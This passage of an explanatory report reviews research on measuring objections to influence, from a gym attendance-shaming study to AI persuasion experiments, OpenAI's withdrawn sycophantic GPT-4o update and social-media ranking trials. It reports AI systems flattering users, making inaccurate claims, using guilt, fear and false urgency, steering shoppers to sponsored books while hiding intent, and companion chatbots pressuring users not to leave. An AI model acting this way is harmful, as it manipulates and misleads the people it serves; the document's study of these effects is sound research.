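Before the month began, each member considered eleven possible levels of attendance, from no visits to 23 or more. For each level, they said whether they would want to be on the list and how much of an $8 reward they would give up to get that choice. The answers ranged from −$8, for giving up the whole reward to stay off the list, to $8, for giving it all up to be on it. The researchers used the answers to decide whether about one member in ten would be on the list, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

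On average, people would pay to hide low attendance and to publicise high attendance. Butera and colleagues combined these prices with actual visits and estimated that the quarter who came least lost significantly from being listed, the next quarter lost a little, and the top half gained. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The email shamed the people who came least, whom a gym presumably most wants to encourage. Its averages hide this harm and make it look like an excellent intervention, with 17% more visits and no net loss to members.

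Even the average of zero probably makes the scheme look better than it is, because the members who signed up had been visiting about twice as often as the typical member, so more of them had something to be proud of. Two features of people's preferences determine whether a whole group gains or loses. One is the standard they measure themselves against. If most people feel proud only when they do clearly better than average, most will feel some shame.

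The other feature is whether falling short hurts more than doing well pleases. Suppose one member makes two more visits than the standard and another makes two fewer. If the first gains $2 and the second loses $3, the pair loses $1, even though their average attendance meets the standard. Both features worked against the scheme at the gym, because the standard was higher than average attendance and shame grew faster than pride.

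Listing everyone would also raise the average that members are compared with. In an example from Butera and colleagues, four visits look good when the average is 3.5 but become embarrassing if publicity raises the average to 4.5. A trial on a small group can therefore miss some of the harm the message would do if everyone received it.

To predict the result of listing every member, the researchers fitted two models of why people care about being seen. In the first, people care how their attendance compares with others', and in the second, what it reveals about their character. Both models predict that attendance would rise by about half and that the average member would be worse off. In the version of the results printed by Fries (2023) in *Replication Report*, the average loss is $3.41 in the first model and $1.18 in the second.

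Public recognition does not always make people worse off overall. Butera and colleagues ran a similar experiment online, in which people raised money for the Red Cross by repeatedly pressing two keys. Publishing their scores raised donations by 13% or 14% in each of three groups. The average effect on well-being was positive among strangers recruited online, close to zero among Berkeley students, and negative among Boston University classmates, who were the most likely to know one another. Three groups are too few to establish that familiarity caused the difference, but the results show that a message can be almost equally effective with two audiences and still hurt one more than the other.

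Fries reran the analysis of these three groups and reproduced the results. Correcting two minor coding errors did not change the conclusions. He also estimated a separate curve for each person, whereas the original analysis had largely averaged people together. Some people placed the same value on being listed whatever their score, some minded only a very low score, and others took pride only in a very high one. The individual estimates are noisy, so Fries advises against relying on them too much. But they suggest that objections can differ even between people with the same score, in which case a developer could not predict from performance alone who will object.

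### Can money measure an objection?

Pricing objections puts them in the same unit as benefits. For every hundred patients, the clinic's graphic message C brings in six more than its informative message B and draws 26 more objections. Suppose each of those 26 patients would pay $5 to avoid the message, and nobody else minds which one they get. The extra objections then cost $130, so C is better than B only if each extra visit is worth more than about $22. A developer could use such prices to set the weights in a weighted sum. But the total would also be $130 if 25 patients would pay $1 each and one would pay $105. The clinic would have to keep the individual prices as well as their sum to notice the patient who would pay $105.

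Butera and colleagues tested whether their prices reflect how much people value recognition. If people value recognition at a certain amount per extra point, paying them that amount in cash should have a similar effect on their effort. The researchers predicted responses to cash on this basis and reported that the predictions were only slightly too high. In Fries's corrected figures, they are 25% to 32% too high in the three groups, and the gap in the largest group is just big enough to be statistically significant. The prices therefore seem roughly right, but a developer shouldn't treat them as exact.

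Willingness-to-pay measures also depend on people knowing what they are valuing. Allcott and Kessler assume that what a household would pay for the reports equals their true effect on its welfare. To make this more plausible, they asked households about a second year of reports after they had experienced the first. The gym's members had to predict how they would feel about an email they had not yet seen. A patient who believed the invented statistic in message D would pay nothing to avoid it, so willingness to pay would miss the deception, as a complaint rate would.

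The way researchers ask can also change the answer. Allcott and Kessler point out that people might offer less if they had to pay from their own pocket instead of giving up part of an unexpected cheque, and that it isn't obvious which answer should count. The gym's $8 limit hid how much the most distressed members would have paid. Someone with little money may also offer less than a richer person to avoid the same humiliation. A sender who added up the offers would then count shaming poor people as less costly than shaming richer people.

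A more basic objection is that some treatment is wrong no matter how much people would pay to avoid it. Butera and colleagues cite political and legal theorists who regard public shaming as an offence against human dignity and a form of mob justice. Others defend it as a way to make people adopt their community's norms. Someone who holds the first view would object to how the $1.93 votes in Michigan were obtained even if nobody had complained. For them, a rule against exposing people to their neighbours would belong in the norm signal, where extra votes could not justify an exception.

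## Experiments in which AI systems persuade people

A language model can talk with each recipient, answer their doubts and change its approach, whereas a campaign letter gives everyone in a group the same text. A developer can also select the model's replies by how much they change people's opinions or behavior. In 2025 and 2026, four research teams published experiments on AI persuasion with more than 90,000 people in total. They measured changes in political opinion, spending, choice of book and time spent chatting. Three of the teams also reported what recipients thought of the model or its messages.

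### Selecting replies that change minds

The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to win them over to one side, then rated the statements again. A control group had no such conversation. The model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points.

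A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The team tried two ways of training for persuasion. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which produced no detectable gain. The second used an outcome reward, for which the team fitted a reward model to 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's belief. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This procedure is milder than reinforcement learning because it doesn't change the persuading model, but it favours the same kind of text.

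Hackenburg and colleagues found that using a reward model to select replies added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point persuasive effect of two openly available Llama models. Persuasion training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. The smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9 and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on a base of 9.8. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

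The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while one told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion, tying the argument to the listener's moral values and starting by drawing out the listener's own views, did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points.

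The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the sizes of these effects may be out of date.

### Do false claims do the persuading?

Most accounts of manipulation exempt rational persuasion, and persuading people with facts and evidence seems to qualify if the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims accurate overall, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

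| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies by predicted belief change (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama models) | No detectable change | +4.9 points |
| Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information | No detectable change | −2.5 points |

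The instruction to present facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, the effect reached 15.9 points. These conversations contained about 22 checkable claims each, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

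These results don't establish that the false claims were what persuaded people. A model that has to supply 22 facts may run out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but that among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not. The experiment with fabricated information also found no clear benefit, but it was a weak test because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 points over the ordinary instruction to use facts. Its estimated effect on persuasion was −0.7 points, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error from about −1.7 to 0.3. This rules out a large benefit from slightly more fabrication, but it is little evidence about a model that lies freely.

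If false claims are mostly a by-product, a developer could penalise them without making replies much less persuasive. The clinic's message D, whose invented statistic brings in more patients than any true message, would then be a harder case than developers usually face. But the developer would still have to add the penalty, because the reward model in these experiments learned only to predict belief change and did not lower a reply's score for a convincing false claim.

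### Manipulative cues and their effects

A conversation can manipulate someone without containing false claims, for instance by making them feel guilty. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured process harm and outcome harm separately. As a proxy for process harm, they used the share of a model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other people or groups, casting doubt on the person's sources of information, casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

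The experiments measured outcome harm by a proxy: whether people changed their beliefs or actions in the direction the model was pushing them. This proxy is loose, because a person can change their mind without being worse off. The researchers had little choice, since they could not ethically set out to do participants real harm.

The experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each considered a public policy, a division of imaginary savings between two funds, or a choice between two invented food supplements. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The model was instructed to use manipulative cues with half of these people, and to avoid deception and invented misinformation with the other half.

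In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the instructions asked for such cues, and 8.8% did when the instructions did not. The goal of persuading seems to have produced some of the cues that were not asked for. In a separate test, with language models playing the participants, Gemini used a manipulative cue in 22.3% of replies when it had a hidden goal and in 1.9% when its task was to help the person decide. A developer who asks a model only to persuade can therefore still get manipulation.

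More cues often made no clear difference to the outcome. The table shows how many people who initially leaned the other way changed sides.

| Topic | Cards only | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and investment, the differences between the two versions of the model could be due to chance. For supplements, the request for manipulative cues clearly raised the number of people who switched. It also strengthened the views of people who already leaned towards the recommended investment: 49% of them became much more committed, compared with 42% without the request. Manipulation can therefore make a model more persuasive. The supplement results are hard to compare with the others, though, because the cards on that topic were written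 as customer reviews and were unusually persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues then looked at which cues were associated with more change in the policy conversations. People were less likely to move in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or sowed doubt about people's sources of information.

These are only correlations. The researchers did not randomly assign cues to conversations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. People who already distrusted the news may have prompted remarks about unreliable media. The team also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, and revised the results after finding a data error. The AI judge that identified the cues was right in 95% of clear cases but only 57% of difficult ones.

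The result for fear doesn't contradict the experiments in which fear appeals worked on average. In those experiments, researchers randomly chose who saw the frightening message. Akbulut and colleagues also counted an appeal to fear only if it exaggerated a danger or made one up, so the clinic's graphic but true message C would not count.

### Steering people towards a sponsored book

Companies have begun to put advertising into AI conversations, so the model that gives advice can also promote a product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how this affects people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose a book they believed they would receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The system randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than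 the others on average, and people choosing without any influence would have picked one about 20% of the time.

About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page, and the other four used a chat assistant running on one of five leading models.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Satisfaction with the session (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
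| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 4.00 |
| Chat with sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 10.7% | 4.19 |
| Chat that promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% | 4.16 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 4.11 |
| Chat that promotes sponsored books and hides its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 4.11 |

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference unless the model was instructed to persuade. That instruction more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. A warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the drop could be due to chance. They may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not bring the share back to its level without persuasion.

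Telling the model to hide its intent made it less effective, because it toned down its promotion. But people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as on the search page, and they were about as likely to notice bias as people who had not been exposed to persuasion. A company that penalised only the bias its customers noticed could push its model towards hiding its intent. Per hundred customers, hiding the intent led to 20.5 fewer sponsored choices and 7.7 fewer customers noticing bias. The model would therefore score higher by hiding its intent if the penalty for each customer who noticed was larger than the reward for about 2.7 sponsored choices.

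The models rarely lied. Salvi and colleagues analysed the conversations in which the model promoted books openly, and found that false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. Uneven treatment was far more common, as the models added caveats to other books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones and described the other books in flat, minimal terms 42 points more often. Caveats about other books were also the best predictor that someone would choose a sponsored book, ahead of any form of praise.

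This is also a correlation, because the models chose when to add caveats. But it resembles the finding that maligning others and sowing doubt were correlated with larger changes of opinion, since in both cases the model made the alternatives to its advice look worse.

This sort of influence is hard to forbid with a rule about single statements. "This one starts slowly" may be true of a novel, but it misleads the customer because the model mentions slow starts only for books that nobody has paid to promote. The clinic's ban on made-up facts would miss this. To catch it, a norm signal would have to compare how the model treats different options.

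### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these chatbots write when a user tries to leave. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye 12% to 23% of the time, and more often in long conversations. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, saying goodbye at the end of each conversation.

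In five of the apps, 37% of the replies to a goodbye were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced none, which suggests that a company can avoid such replies if it wants to. The results don't show whether the other companies trained their chatbots to keep users from leaving or whether the characters learned clingy behaviour from stories in their training data.

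De Freitas and colleagues then tested five kinds of reply on 1,161 people. Each participant talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, in an imaginary exchange with a company's app. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

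| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time (seconds) | Intent to quit | Intent to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 3.6 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.9 | 42 | 70 | 62 |
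| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.6 | 63 | 74 | 67 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the plain farewell. De Freitas and colleagues report increases of up to 14 times, though the average message counts imply nearly 16. The most effective reply was mild: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not depend on a bond between the user and the chatbot.

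People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. Replies that hinted at something more made them curious but did not make them expect a more enjoyable conversation. Harsher replies made people angry, which led them to write back. Among 250 participants who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving. One who had been told they could not go asked, "Are you threatening me?", which a reward for engagement would count as a success.

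If people do what they say, the harshest replies would eventually lose a company customers. Forbidding the user to leave raised the intent to quit by 28 points and made people more willing to see the company sued. The hint that the user would miss something raised none of the measured risks, although people rated it as more manipulative than the plain farewell. An objection signal based on cancellations or criticism would therefore penalise the chatbot for forbidding the user to leave but not for the hint, which was the most effective manipulation.

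This comparison may make the hint look less harmful than it is. Participants read it only once, in a conversation that was not their own, and someone who saw the same trick every evening might tire of it. The neutral reply in that experiment was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have raised the baseline intent to quit.

### When objections track manipulation

In the companion experiment, how manipulative people found a reply predicted their objections fairly well, and more consistently than how negative or impolite they found it. But people saw replies that hinted at something more as manipulative and were still no more inclined to quit or criticise the app. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a polite or friendly tone protects the milder replies from objections. Perhaps people also think a small trick to keep them chatting is not worth a complaint. If so, their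 lack of objection is a judgment about how much the trick matters, and a developer should take it seriously. But a developer who believes that companion apps shouldn't exploit curiosity to keep people from leaving would need a norm signal to enforce that view.

Most people in the bookshop experiment noticed no bias. In the openly persuasive version, fewer than one customer in four reported it, but their reports were fairly reliable, since about 80% of the books they named as promoted really were sponsored. Satisfaction did not reveal the persuasion either. Customers exposed to it were about as satisfied as those who used the neutral chat, and at least as satisfied as those who used the search page.

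Ratings can even favour the manipulative version. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate the model on several scales from 1 to 5. In the policy conversations, the version instructed to manipulate scored 4.24 for helpfulness and the other version scored 4.25. In the supplement conversations, the manipulative version scored 3.16 and the other 2.71. A developer who used these ratings as an objection signal would have detected no problem with manipulation in the policy conversations and would have rewarded it in the supplement conversations.

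More specific questions helped only on some topics. On policy, people rated the manipulative version slightly lower for balance (3.50 against 3.70) and for concern with helping them decide well (3.50 against 3.64). With about 1,200 people in each group, these differences are probably real. But on supplements, the manipulative version scored higher on both questions, perhaps because the other version seemed so repetitive and unhelpful that people marked it down on everything.

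Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in place of the book they had chosen, to measure how much they valued it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions of the shop. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion created genuine conviction. But the customers were judging the books partly by what the model had told them, so their choices could not show whether that information was one-sided.

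The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the openly persuasive version, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, as did 10 of 133 on the search page. Some people therefore objected to the influence once they understood it, although most kept their original choice.

The explanation may have caused some of this change by presenting the experiment as a study of manipulation. About one in seven keepers also switched in the version with labels, where people already knew that the chat was promoting certain books. A developer using this method would have to describe the influence neutrally. The clinic could try it on message D by telling a few hundred recipients afterwards that it had invented the statistic, correcting the figure, and asking whether they minded. It would then learn how many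 of the 94% who didn't complain would object if they knew.

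## Records from social media feeds and chatbots in use

In the experiments on AI persuasion, researchers could compare people's behavior with their opinions of the influence. Companies seldom publish both kinds of data about their products. OpenAI came close in 2025, when it explained why it had withdrawn a ChatGPT update within days of its release. Test users had liked the update, and their approval had misled the company.

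### A chatbot that pleased its users

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

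OpenAI already trained its models on several weighted reward signals, which covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down seems a natural objection signal, and OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers. The company believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

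OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a new signal can weaken the influence of an existing one. In this example, the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. If the thumbs weight rises to 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so training now reinforces flattery even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

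Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. If users' approval favoured flattery in training, it would also favour it in the test.

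OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it, so the company had no norm signal for it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. These users approved even though they could see all the flattery, unlike the patients misled by the clinic's message D.

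It is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, the company would have had to train two models that differed only in that signal and compare them.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It also added tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

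Most of these changes affect the decision to release a model, not the reward it trains on. High approval cannot outweigh a veto at release. But the veto comes after training, when the algorithm has already reinforced the flattering answers, so the developer has to find out why and train again.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

In Meta's test of advertising text, the model trained on clicks raised the click rate from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues counted clicks, views, advertisements and the variations of each advertisement in their main analysis, but they did not measure whether people who saw the advertisements disliked them, complained or felt misled.

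Advertisers with the new model created 18.5% more ad variations, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions. Advertisers had to select each text before Facebook showed it to anyone, and this may have kept out the most offensive ones. But if a text sells, an advertiser has less reason to reject it for being irritating or slightly misleading.

None of this is evidence that the advertisements became more objectionable. Meta assigned advertisers to the two models at random, which makes the result for clicks credible, but nobody recorded how objectionable the advertisements were, so the experiment couldn't detect a change in that. This omission would matter more outside advertising. Jiang and colleagues suggest using the same method to rewrite public messages about vaccination and energy use, and many people have disliked home energy reports without telling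 the sender.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In 2023 the algorithm of Twitter, now called X, ordered tweets by predicting ten kinds of response, such as sharing a tweet, replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. Users could switch to a chronological feed, which showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed, so outside researchers could compare ranking by engagement with a simple alternative.

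In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two feeds for 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person could not read them yet. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the emotions its author expressed, reported what they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side.

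The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Rating by the user | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

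The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms keep the ranking methods that bring people back. Readers were a little happier (0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, as the company wanted. But the political tweets in that feed were ones people wanted less than those in their chronological feed.

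One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving a tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then keeping each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile than the engagement feed. However, nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and the new feed contained fewer tweets from people the reader disagreed with.

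An objection signal collected only from recipients misses the objections of anyone else a message harms. Readers object to tweets that insult their own side, but nobody collects ratings from the people insulted in the tweets those readers enjoy. A developer who wants fewer such insults needs a norm signal or ratings from both sides.

Milli and colleagues used a signal of this kind to break ties. Users could give only three answers when rating tweets, so many tweets had equal scores. The researchers ranked the less hostile of these higher instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It also did not lower the feed's score by users' own ratings, because it only chose between tweets they had rated equally.

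These simulations had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might get a different result, for instance by finding civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. Platforms also rarely have explicit ratings of individual posts, so some researchers, including Milli, have tried to infer what users value from their behaviour.

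### What a comparison of feeds cannot establish

Comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment rules out differences in taste between people, so it is a good way to find out which tweets the algorithm selected. It is much weaker evidence about why the algorithm selected those tweets or how they affected anyone later.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data by account. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained more visibility in the engagement feed, as did accounts that Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to or shared. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for posting style, verification and Musk's attention.

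The result is consistent with an algorithm that rewarded agitating content without favoring any political side. But nobody assigned accounts at random to post such content, and the accounts that post it may also have more devoted followers, whose activity could raise their visibility whatever they posted. Efstratiou and colleagues say their work describes what users saw and is not a strict causal assessment. The audit of companion apps likewise could not establish what had caused the manipulative replies.

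The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline. Milli and colleagues point out that people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, whose tweets then appear in the chronological feed too. If recommendations had already shaped whom people followed, the audit would understate the algorithm's influence.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

A later experiment on X found evidence of this effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political views more conservative, but switching the other way had no clear effect on their views. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to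 follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

A developer who tested an outcome reward only by removing it could therefore wrongly conclude that it had done no harm. This makes it harder to interpret an earlier experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), which moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. They spent substantially less time on the platforms, but Gauthier and colleagues report that the users' political attitudes did not detectably change. The chronological feeds also showed more untrustworthy content, so dropping the engagement signal is no substitute for adding a quality signal.

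Other researchers kept the platforms' algorithms but changed how prominently certain posts appeared. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed several attitudes such as distrust, hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The study had 1,256 participants. For a week in summer 2024, a browser extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Each of these two groups had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

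*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The experiment lasted six months around the 2024 election and included 9,386 people. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties' supporters and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about them. The last added news from reliable sources with varied politics.

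| Experiment | Change to the feed | Use of the platform | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned on | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned off | Engagement down 0.06, possibly by chance | No clear change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | No clear change | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |
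| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added | No clear change | 2.5 points colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Average of five new rankings | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Gap in warmth between own and other party 1.5 points smaller |

The points are on a scale from 0 to 100, so the changes in attitude are small. Stray and colleagues estimate that the change they measured is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but people do most of their scrolling on phones, so changing a whole platform might have a larger effect.

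The new rankings' effect on engagement depended on the platform. They increased the average time people spent on X, which suggests that X had not already been showing people the posts that would keep them there longest. On Facebook, the new rankings reduced use. In the 2024 analysis by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile posts down had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or shares, but that part of the experiment had about 700 people and could have missed a modest loss.

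When Piccardi and colleagues placed short surveys in people's feeds, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. These differences were no longer clear in the survey after the experiment. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants across all the groups said they had noticed nothing, so a feed can evidently make people angrier without their noticing a change.

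Stray and colleagues found a conflict in the other direction. People with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. Most of the decline came from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The news ranking was also one of the two that clearly reduced polarization, by 0.044 standard deviations, so a developer who relied on users' reports would have penalised a change that made users less hostile to their opponents.

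The other ranking, which promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, reduced polarization by almost the same amount, 0.042, with no statistically significant worsening of people's experiences. Measuring both polarization and people's experiences therefore makes it fairly easy to choose between these two rankings, much as counting complaints would have made it fairly easy to choose among the four letters in Wisconsin.

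A less hostile feed can be more enjoyable. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, the researchers randomly assigned users a chronological feed, one that maximised predicted engagement, or one that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80% more of the content it amplified most, such as moral outrage, than the chronological feed. For political posts alone, the increase was 57%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*.

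People using the feed with less extreme content enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than those using the engagement feed. But the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so a company that measured only those actions would have had no reason to prefer either feed.

The engagement feed also led people to underestimate how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Someone who thinks everyone else accepts such posts may be less likely to report them. If so, a feed trained on engagement could gradually reduce the complaints its developer relies on to correct it.

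## Surveys and written rules on acceptable influence

Complaints are an unreliable guide to what is acceptable, so a norm signal needs a standard from another source. A developer could survey the public about which kinds of influence it accepts, or borrow existing rules from law, professional codes and the documents AI companies write for their models.

### What people approve of

The most extensive surveys concern nudges by governments. Between 2015 and 2018, Lucia Reisch, Cass Sunstein and their colleagues surveyed people in 18 countries, including Brazil, China, Germany, Japan, South Africa and the US. *Behavioral Economics and Public Opinion* describes the method. At least 1,000 people in each country read descriptions of 15 hypothetical policies in random order and said whether they would approve of each if their government adopted it. The policies included food labels, education campaigns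 and defaults, which apply unless a person opts out.

*Do Europeans like nudges?* found broad support for 12 of 15 policies in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the UK, and broad opposition to the other three. Those three were a default donation to the Red Cross, a default charge to offset the carbon emissions of flights, and subliminal cinema advertisements against smoking and overeating.

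Purpose seems to matter more than technique. The Marketing Society's *Go on, nudge me* reports that in a similar US survey, 80% approved of automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans, but 73% disapproved of a policy that would donate $50 from each person's tax return to the Red Cross unless they opted out. Both policies are defaults that people can refuse, but the pension default saves money for the person it affects, while the Red Cross default takes money from anyone who fails to notice it. A norm signal therefore needs to take account of who benefits, because one that treated all defaults alike would be wrong about one of these policies.

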